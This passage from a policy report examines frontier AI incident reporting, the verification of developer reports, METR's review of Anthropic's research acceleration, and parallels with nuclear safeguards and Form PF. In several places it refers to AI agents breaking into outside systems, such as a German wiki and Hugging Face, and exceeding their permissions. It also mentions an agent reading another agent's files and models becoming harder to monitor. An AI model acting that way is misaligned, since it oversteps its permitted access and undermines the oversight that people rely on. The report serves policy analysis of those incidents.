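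OpenAI's handling of other incidents shows how little guidance the law gives. The company filed a serious incident report after its agents also took over a German wiki in the spring. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit that event into any of the Act's four types. Yet Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. If a company with specialist lawyers treats similar events differently, officials can't assume that the reports they receive are a fair sample of incidents.

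### What a regular report would have shown

A quarterly report for January to March, arriving at the end of April, could have described the conditions that made the breach possible, though it would not have predicted the breach itself. It could have included how many agents OpenAI ran in hacking tests, which safeguards OpenAI switched off, and what separated the tests from the internet. A monitoring body might have asked how well OpenAI had checked that separation. It might equally have accepted the answer without following up, since nobody had yet seen such an escape.

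The next report, covering April to June, would have been more revealing, because OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. With a month's delay, it would have arrived at the end of July, after the attack. If OpenAI had filed it on the last day of the quarter, it would have arrived about two weeks before the attack. Even then, OpenAI might have left the activity out because it honestly thought it unimportant.

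An automatic trigger would have worked better. If the irregular activity in May included agents exceeding their permissions, and the law had required developers to report that within four business days, officials would have heard by the first week of June and had about a month to ask questions before the attack. Public accounts don't establish exactly what OpenAI saw in May, so this is the most a reporting rule could have achieved, and it might have achieved less.

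### Reporting near misses

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote two months after the breach, draws lessons for the law. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. It makes seven recommendations:

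- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

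The recommendation to cover internal use would have made the most difference in July. A law that applies only after release would not cover such cases. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for instance, treats frontier AI as seriously as nuclear power and aviation but would require reports only on incidents after deployment.

Near misses need a careful definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines them as events that could have caused harm but didn't. This definition is sensible for research but far too broad for a legal duty. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in a quarter and try to exceed their permissions in one of every 10,000. The company would have to report 100 near misses, more than one a day, and officials would soon stop reading the reports.

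If an agent gets into a system it had no permission to enter, the company should send a notice within days, whether or not anyone was harmed. If the company's controls stop the attempt, the company should instead count it in its next quarterly report. A sudden rise in the count would warn officials that the controls were under strain.

Companies will report doubtful cases more readily if doing so doesn't count against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission already says a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI's proposed protection would go further, but a law should withhold it from companies that report late or omit what they know.

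California may act first. In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the state's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The lower threshold has attracted more attention, but only the disclosure rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

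## How the reports can be checked

A report can come from the right company at the right time and still mislead the officials who read it. The model in the specimen report solved 45 percent of its hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 70 percent with 50 million. Four different failures could leave officials believing that 45 percent was the limit:

- False statement: the company knows the higher score but writes 45 percent for both budgets.
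- Selective statement: the company reports the lower-budget score, which is accurate, and leaves out the other.
- Honest error: an analyst copies the wrong figure into the form.
- Unmeasured fact: the company never ran the test with the larger budget, so it has no higher score to report.

Anthropic's reports on its own risks contain real examples of everything on this list except a false statement. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the company's February report and found an honest error in its summary of a staff survey, which counted one missing answer as a "no". In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen requests to a model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. If Anthropic had described its safeguards to a regulator during those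 months, it would have given a wrong answer without anyone lying. The selective statement also dates from August and came to light because Anthropic had let METR read its private documents.

### What each check can catch

| Check | False statement | Selective statement | Honest error | Unmeasured fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring body's own tests | Yes, about capabilities | Yes, about capabilities | Yes, about capabilities | Yes, about capabilities |
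| Chip and data-centre records | Yes, about computing | Yes, about computing | Yes, about computing | Rarely |
| Comparison between companies | Gives a hint | Gives a hint | Gives a hint | Yes, if others measured it |
| Requests for information | Only if answers conflict | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if officials ask |
| Outside assessors with internal access | Yes, unless the records are false too | Yes | Yes | Finds the gap, not the answer |
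| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Penalties for false statements | Deter it | Only if the law covers misleading omissions | No | No |

A monitoring body that has the model can run the hacking test itself at both budgets. It would find the higher score whatever the reason it was missing from the report, so testing is the best single check on claims about capability. But a developer may not hand over the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister did not say whether any developer had withheld a model.

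A government can check the computing a developer reports against chip and data-centre records. A developer could edit its own clusters' logs but not the electricity meter, which gives a rough measure of total computing. If a company reports 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site should need about 140 megawatts. A steady draw of 250 megawatts would suggest that the company had left some chips out of its report. The meter can't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

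Comparing companies' reports seldom proves that one is wrong, but it shows officials what to investigate. If four developers report tests of several AI agents working together and a fifth leaves the field blank, the fifth has probably not run any. But if all five leave it blank, officials may never think to ask about such tests.

Requests for information work best against selective reporting. Once officials ask for every score at every budget, the company must either disclose the 70 percent or lie. If it forges the records, officials may be able to find out only from a whistleblower. California's SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, but its special protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a falsified score would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which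 protects employees who report illegal conduct.

A penalty for false statements makes lying more expensive. The expected cost is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance that officials discover the lie, so it is almost nothing if nobody checks the reports. If the chance is 10 percent, California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $100,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. The European maximum for a company with €50 billion in turnover is €1.5 billion, so the expected cost is €150 million.

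### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR carried out the fullest outside check so far of a developer's claims about its own research. It examined whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster, and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR's staff did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves, and were not given the chance.

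The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models and dated them by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. The recent internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

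| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The interval in the first row is narrower than it should be because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives the wider range in the second row, and METR said most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Comparing companies can raise a question without settling it, as with the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or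 that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8 and other factors 0.2, so the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2.

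Anthropic's staff also estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. In an earlier study of staff surveys, METR (2026) found that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. But a 12-fold gain for individuals doesn't contradict a twofold gain for the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, shows how both could be true. Training compute did not grow faster, so research methods would have had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, researchers' labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a roughly tenfold increase. The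 result depends heavily on those assumptions, so it can test whether the poll is plausible but can't confirm it.

### What the August report had left out

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, as Brinsa describes. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

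The public statement was true on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that point. Cotra explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met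 its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

### The redactions

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included intermediate measures of training, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also refused some requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

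Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons, asked for the full text. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not supply the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

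Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence is fair, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding it from a government body that can keep commercial secrets. A reporting law could give such a body the right to see whatever the outside assessors saw.

METR's position was also less secure than that of a public inspector with legal powers, whose access would not depend on a company's invitation. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

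### How far one case can be generalised

The assessment shows that a company can publish a true but misleading statement, and that a small team with access to private documents can discover this in a few weeks. The work took about 27 person-weeks. A monitoring body would need about three full-time staff to do the same at five developers every year, or about twelve to do it every quarter. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff.

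One case can't show how often company reports mislead. Anthropic invited the evaluators in, and companies that refuse may have more to hide or may just be more secretive. METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website, but those companies also chose to take part. Even a random sample would have to be large. If inspectors checked ten reports at random and found no false statements, up to 26 percent of all reports could still contain them, at a 95 percent confidence level.

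The case is also poor evidence about whether a review would catch deliberate fraud. METR worked mainly from what Anthropic gave it. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said its methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

METR's reviews of the February and August reports suggest that inspectors should judge a company's evidence separately from its conclusion. In its May review of the February report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. An official who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved a badly supported report.

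### Trust but verify in California

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to AI the proverb "trust, but verify," which President Reagan made famous during arms talks with the Soviet Union. Governor Newsom had commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047. It recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, reports of harmful events, and assessments by outsiders with legal protection for their research. It warned against relying on companies alone, citing the tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about the dangers of smoking.

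In a November 2026 study, Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe SB 53 as an example of this approach. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the expertise, but public bodies have the power to verify the developers' claims. The researchers present the law as a way to gather evidence when acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. They also conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

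SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. As passed, the law requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and a developer can comply by truthfully writing that none did. The emergency services office, which receives the confidential summaries of internal use, has no power under the law to test a model or inspect a company's records. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. SB 53 therefore has no systematic verification, as critics say, although its whistleblower protections and ban on false statements give companies some reason to be accurate.

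Checking the reports would take skilled people as well as money and legal powers. Few people can do this work, and they move between the organisations involved. One writer of the Carnegie study has since joined California's emergency services office, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Cuéllar also co-led the 2025 report. A member of the study's advisory group now works at OpenAI. California benefits if specialists join the office that reads the reports, but it should restrict them from reviewing a company they have just left or are about to join.

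### European powers and Illinois audits

The European Commission's AI Office can check a developer's report without being invited to. It began requesting information in August 2026, and its requests have included questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must state its purpose, the information the Commission wants, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong answer. The fines also apply to incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer can be fined for a misleadingly selective answer even if everything in it is true.

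Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. The office must first consult the board of national representatives. It can then require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to test the model. METR already gives the office technical help. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives false information.

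These powers deal fairly well with three of the four failures in the hacking example. Officials can ask for the missing score, compare it with the test records, and run the test if nobody has done so. Forged records would still be hard to detect, though a forged test score would be hard to maintain once the office could test the model itself. The office doesn't have enough staff to pursue all of the hundreds of possible questions, and regular reports would help it choose among them.

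Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Unlike a request for information, an annual audit happens whether or not an official suspects anything. An auditor who can compare a company's private records with its public claims could have noticed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, but one who reads only the documents the company selects would probably have missed it.

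Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors will need similar supervision, and Illinois should arrange it before the first audits, since auditors in a new profession may otherwise compete for clients by asking fewer questions.

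### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear safeguards are the longest-running system in which the parties under inspection report on themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. At each site they compare the accounts with what is physically there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

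material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60. It should have 480 left. If inspectors measure 471, they have to explain a gap of 9 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

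Inspectors can also use chemical analysis to catch a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Samples indicated it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Iraq showed a different weakness. Inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s, and Iraq's accounts for the declared material had largely balanced. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Helped by information that an Iraqi defector gave American officials, they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had not entered because Iraq had not declared them.

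The IAEA had been checking whether declarations were correct, and after 1991 it also tried to establish whether they were complete. In 1992 its board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and required states to provide the designs of new facilities as soon as they decided to build them. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, must also declare uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. The protocol also allows inspectors to visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work.

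A monitoring body could verify everything an AI company reports about its declared models and still miss one the company had kept for its own researchers. To find that model, the body would have to look beyond the report, for example by asking cloud companies about large customers or comparing a data centre's total computing with the jobs the developer had listed. Companies should also report large training runs when they plan them, as states now declare new nuclear facilities before building them.

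The comparison with plutonium fails in several ways. Plutonium is scarce and physical, so a kilogram that leaves one store must be somewhere else. Someone can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the original, so inspectors can't detect the copying by checking whether anything is missing. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little from year to year, while better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Chips are easier to count than weights, but the same chips can switch within a day from running a harmless service to training a dangerous model.

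The IAEA needs the consent of sovereign states, and the Additional Protocol binds only those that accept it. AI inspectors have an easier task within their own country, because the government can pass a law that gives them access to a company's offices and data centres, and can ask a court to enforce it. The government has no such power over developers in other countries, where lessons from nuclear inspections would matter most.

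### Penalties and candour

Harsh penalties could worsen the loss of candour that Mulani and Whittlestone feared from compulsory reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's August report because the company had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, provided that it wasn't silently leaving out the worst. If a law punished Anthropic for admitting its eleven-month classifier gap, another company might decide not to look for gaps of its own.

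A law can punish deception without punishing disclosure. ARI's proposal does this by protecting truthful admissions and honest corrections. California bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU is stricter, since the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers that result from negligence. The threat of fines gives companies a reason to check their figures, but officials should use fines sparingly against a company that corrects itself first.

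For decades, American pilots who break a rule by accident have usually been able to avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. AI developers could benefit from similar rules, but there are so few developers that removing a company's name would rarely hide which one had reported.

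The protection needs limits, or companies could use a correction to escape the consequences of a lie. A correction should count only if the company sends it promptly after discovering the error and before officials ask about the subject. The correction should also explain how the error arose and list the earlier reports that contain it. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would qualify if the company corrected it promptly after METR pointed it out. A company that wrote 45 percent while its managers were discussing the 70 percent score would not qualify, even if it corrected the form the next day.

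The authority should not fine a company for disclosing a danger, but it must still be able to make the company address it. If a company discloses that a filter has been failing for eleven months, for example, the authority must be able to order it to repair the filter and test what got through.

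## Who sees the reports and what they are used for

Even an accurate report may change nothing, because the officials who receive it can rarely act on it themselves. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security collected developers' answers to its survey. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a study of how such information should move through the US government, found that the bureau was poorly placed to share information it had obtained under the Defense Production Act with other agencies at scale.

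### One report's path through government

Suppose the company in the specimen report files its second version on 15 June, a month before release. A well-run monitoring body would handle it in six steps:

1. The company uploads the report to a secure portal. Staff record the time and check for empty fields, and only a few of them can open the full text.
2. Within a day, an analyst looks for anything that can't wait. Two entries qualify, because the model's hacking score has jumped and an agent has read another agent's private files for reasons nobody can explain.
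3. Over the next week, analysts compare the figures with the company's August report and with other developers' latest filings.
4. The body advises the ministries concerned. It tells the cyber security agency what kinds of software the model can break into, and tells the finance ministry that banks have about three weeks to install overdue fixes.
5. After the release, it publishes whatever can no longer help a rival or an attacker.
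6. At the end of the year, it revises the form. It adds a field on agents' access to one another's files, since the company mentioned the May incident only in answer to the open question.

Advice is the hardest step to get right because each recipient needs something different. The finance ministry, for example, doesn't need the date of a company's next training run, and sharing that date more widely adds risk. Mulani and Whittlestone listed three groups that would need advice from their British pilot: regulators, bodies that write technical standards, and security and scientific advisers. They wanted officials and companies to agree in advance on how widely each piece of information could be shared. Their model was the Traffic Light Protocol used in cyber security, in which the sender marks a document with a colour that shows who may read it.

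### The clearing-house proposal

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee written while Biden's order was in force, proposed a clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities. Company staff, outside testers and independent researchers would send reports to one office in the Bureau of Industry and Security. The office would sort the reports and pass each one to a working group of agencies, companies and civil society organisations that could address the danger. Reporting would be mandatory for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and voluntary for everyone else.

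Six working groups would cover chemical weapons, biological weapons, cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, deception and persuasion, and loss of control. An agency with the right expertise would lead each group. For threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council would take over.

Under the proposal, one central office would receive the reports, but responsibility for responding would be spread more widely. A single office helps because someone who finds a dangerous capability may not otherwise know whom to tell, and companies would have only one form to deal with. But the office's staff could not know enough about both nuclear weapons and hospital computers to handle every danger themselves.

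*Coordinated Disclosure*, the longer study behind the memo, describes a hypothetical case. A company finds partway through a training run that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The clearing house alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms the result. Agencies then use the model to find and fix weaknesses across several industries. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

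This outcome depends on the defenders having a year. The memo would not restrict what companies do with their models, so a company could report a model's new skill in June and release the model in July. Some fixes take a month, but replacing old equipment in a power station takes much longer.

Loss of control is different because no existing agency is responsible for it. Under the memo's proposal, the federal testing centre would handle such risks until a more suitable agency was found. The attack on Hugging Face was a case of this kind, so the centre might have had more work than any other agency.

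The office could also receive too many reports, because a company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything. *Coordinated Disclosure* cites the CyberTipline, an American system for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. The study suggests standard forms, and electronic signatures so that the office could handle reports from known experts first.

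The memo describes the first version of the clearing house as a fire alarm, which is better at catching sudden jumps than gradual change. The memo proposes adding continuous monitoring once there is firm evidence that models affect national security. The events of summer 2026 seem to have provided that evidence.

### Who could see what

The clearing house would mostly pass information between government agencies. Kolt and colleagues also considered who outside government should see this information. Under their scheme, only government would receive information about development and deployment, such as a model's architecture and the company's training plans. Government, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own.

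The table applies the scheme to the specimen report. The last column suggests what the public could also see.

| Entry in the specimen report | Recipients under the scheme | What could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and hardware | Government | The rough scale, after release |
| Next large training run | Government | Nothing until the run is over |
| Intended uses | Government | Everything, at release |
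| Internal deployment | Government, if it counts as a current application | That it is happening, and since when |
| Hacking scores | Government, developers, experts | Scores and test conditions, at release |
| How testers beat the filter | Government, developers, experts | The number of successes, without the methods |
| Security of the weights | Government, developers, experts | Whether an outsider has reviewed it |
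| The unexplained incident in May | Government, developers, experts | A short account, once the company has fixed the cause |

The rule that only contributors receive information gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme. It matters less for companies that must report by law, but it could still attract foreign developers the law doesn't cover. Companies have worried that exchanging test results might break competition law, so the Federation of American Scientists suggested legal protection for sharing safety information.

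The scheme shares security information too widely. Other developers and outside experts would receive descriptions of a company's encryption, access controls and staff screening, which a thief would want. If ten organisations hold a copy and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent. Kolt and colleagues allow companies to disclose dangerous capabilities to some agencies and not others, and the same restriction would suit security details.

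Safeguards and trade secrets can overlap. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard that rivals should learn about, but it may also make the model more useful and therefore be a trade secret. A monitoring body would have to settle such cases one at a time, preferably after hearing from the company.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Companies have good reasons to want their reports kept confidential. A rival could copy a training method, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which company to steal from. A published account of a model's skill at attacking one type of software would show criminals which type to target. Companies will also write more cautiously if they expect their reports to become public. The Federation of American Scientists would therefore exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. It would also have companies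 leave out architecture, training data and training techniques, whereas Kolt and colleagues would collect all three.

Leaving the most valuable secrets out of the reports is safer, because one office handles every company's reports and those secrets could be stolen from it. But without them, officials would find it harder to tell whether a jump in ability came from a new method that other companies might soon discover. When a jump occurred, officials could ask the company about it or read the details at the company's offices.

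The case for publishing the reports is that officials make mistakes and can become too close to the companies they watch. A small office that talks every week to the same five developers may gradually adopt their view of what is normal. Outsiders can't notice this if they see neither the reports nor what the office did with them. IFP generally favours public disclosure but accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for government.

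A government can publish the blank form and its definitions even if every answer is secret. Researchers can then find flaws in the form without seeing a completed copy, as they did with the form that American hedge funds file.

### What a published total gives away

Publishing only combined figures protects each company's data poorly when so few companies report. Suppose one developer reports that its agents used 30 million chip-hours in a quarter, another reports 50 million, and the government publishes the total of 80 million. The first company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that its rival used 50 million.

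Suppose three companies report using 30 million, 50 million and 20 million, and only the total of 100 million is published. The first company can work out that the other two used 70 million between them, but not how much each used. If the second has mentioned its 50 million in a press release, the first can work out the third's figure too. Publishing the average instead is no safer, because everyone knows how many companies reported and can calculate the total from it.

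Having five companies doesn't help much if one of them is far larger than the rest. If they used 80, 10, 4, 3 and 3 million chip-hours, the second-largest company can subtract its own 10 million from the total to find that the other four used 90 million. If it assumed that the largest company used all of this, its estimate would be only an eighth too high. Rounding the total helps a little. In the two-company case, if the total were rounded to the nearest 10 million, the first company would know only that its rival used between 45 and 55 million.

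Combined figures also give the public less information than they appear to. If one developer's agents go from using 10 million chip-hours to 40 million while another's fall from 50 million to 20 million, the total stays at 60 million and the public sees neither change.

Even with data from 1,833 advisers to hedge funds, the SEC has to hide some entries in the statistics it publishes. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), the figures are usually at least six months old when they appear. This delay protects companies, but in six months AI capabilities would grow by a factor of 1.8 or 3.3 at the doubling times discussed earlier, seven months and 3.5 months respectively. A monitoring body could sooner release figures that companies have agreed to make public, along with its own judgements, for example that hacking ability is rising at most developers.

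### Whether monitors have the capacity

The teams proposed to handle this work have grown quickly. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two experts could run their pilot. A year later, *Coordinated Disclosure* estimated that a clearing house would need 15 staff. IFP now proposes 184 staff for CAISI.

| Body | Staff | Budget a year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pilot, 2023 | 3 | No estimate | Proposed |
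| American clearing house, 2024 | 15 | $8 million | Proposed |
| CAISI | About 22, if each costs what IFP expects | $10 million | Operating |
| CAISI under IFP's plan | 184 | At least $84 million | Proposed |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Operating |

The figure of 22 is rough, since CAISI may pay less per person or spend more on computing. If it is about right, the centre would need to grow about eightfold to match the plan. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended a similar budget of $50 million to $100 million.

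These teams would do different jobs. If five developers each filed a report every quarter, the two experts in the British pilot would have 20 reports a year to read, or about 22 working days of staff time per report. That is enough time to read a report and ask good questions, but not to test the models as well. The clearing house expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At the upper end, each of its 15 staff would handle one every three or four working days, which would give them time to sort the reports but not to analyse them much. CAISI under IFP's plan would test models, place staff inside companies and advise the rest of government.

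A government that can't afford 184 people can therefore still use reports, as long as it keeps them few and short. IFP considers CAISI's independence and access to decision-makers more important than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. Three analysts who can get a warning to a minister the same day may achieve more than 50 whose warnings pass through four layers of management.

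### What monitors have produced so far

There is little public evidence yet of what monitoring bodies do with compulsory reports. The British government based its trends report on tests of models. The answers to the 2024 American survey did not lead to a regular public assessment.

The European Commission's AI Office has gone furthest. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the office presented a stocktaking of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum, which includes people from companies and civil society. Two days later, the board of national representatives heard a technological stocktaking. These are the right subjects and audiences for a central monitoring body. Readers can't tell from the public account of the meetings whether the office drew on companies' confidential reports or on published research, so they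 can't judge how much the reports added.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

California has a portal where developers and members of the public can send confidential reports, according to Cal OES. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and the law requires it to combine the incidents and leave out companies' names. The summary may contain very little, since Cal OES has already decided that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. A summary that listed no incidents for 2026 would badly mislead legislators about that year.

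### Form PF

American investment funds have filed confidential reports for much longer. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. Regulators had known little about hedge funds and other private funds, so Congress also required their advisers to report on the funds' borrowing, investments and trading partners. Since 2012 the advisers have filed these reports with the SEC on Form PF. The SEC shares the data with the council through the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. The funds now hold more than $16 trillion.

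SEC staff use the data to look for funds with unusual results, choose which advisers to inspect, and test claims in the press about what funds are doing. They contact advisers whose figures look wrong, and in 2018 the SEC charged 13 advisers who had repeatedly failed to file. In their 2024 rule, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers*, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, said the form had provided a baseline picture of the industry.

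The benefit to the council is harder to see. The SEC staff report gives one concrete example, an analysis of short-term investment vehicles, part of which appeared in the council's 2024 annual report. When the council updated the analysis a year later, it used the public statistics. The council may have used the confidential data in other ways privately, but after 13 years of filings, officials should be able to mention more than one example.

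Reviews of the council suggest that it has seldom acted on risks of any kind. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts four firms that the council placed under stricter supervision, none of them hedge funds, and all four had been released by 2018. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) that the council's powers did not match its mission, partly because regulators can ignore its recommendations. In July 2026 the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) reported that the committee responsible for considering such firms had not met once in five years, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. The council explained that nobody had selected a firm for the committee to consider and that two other committees were monitoring risks, but these reasons are less convincing for 20 missed meetings in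 a row than they would be for one.

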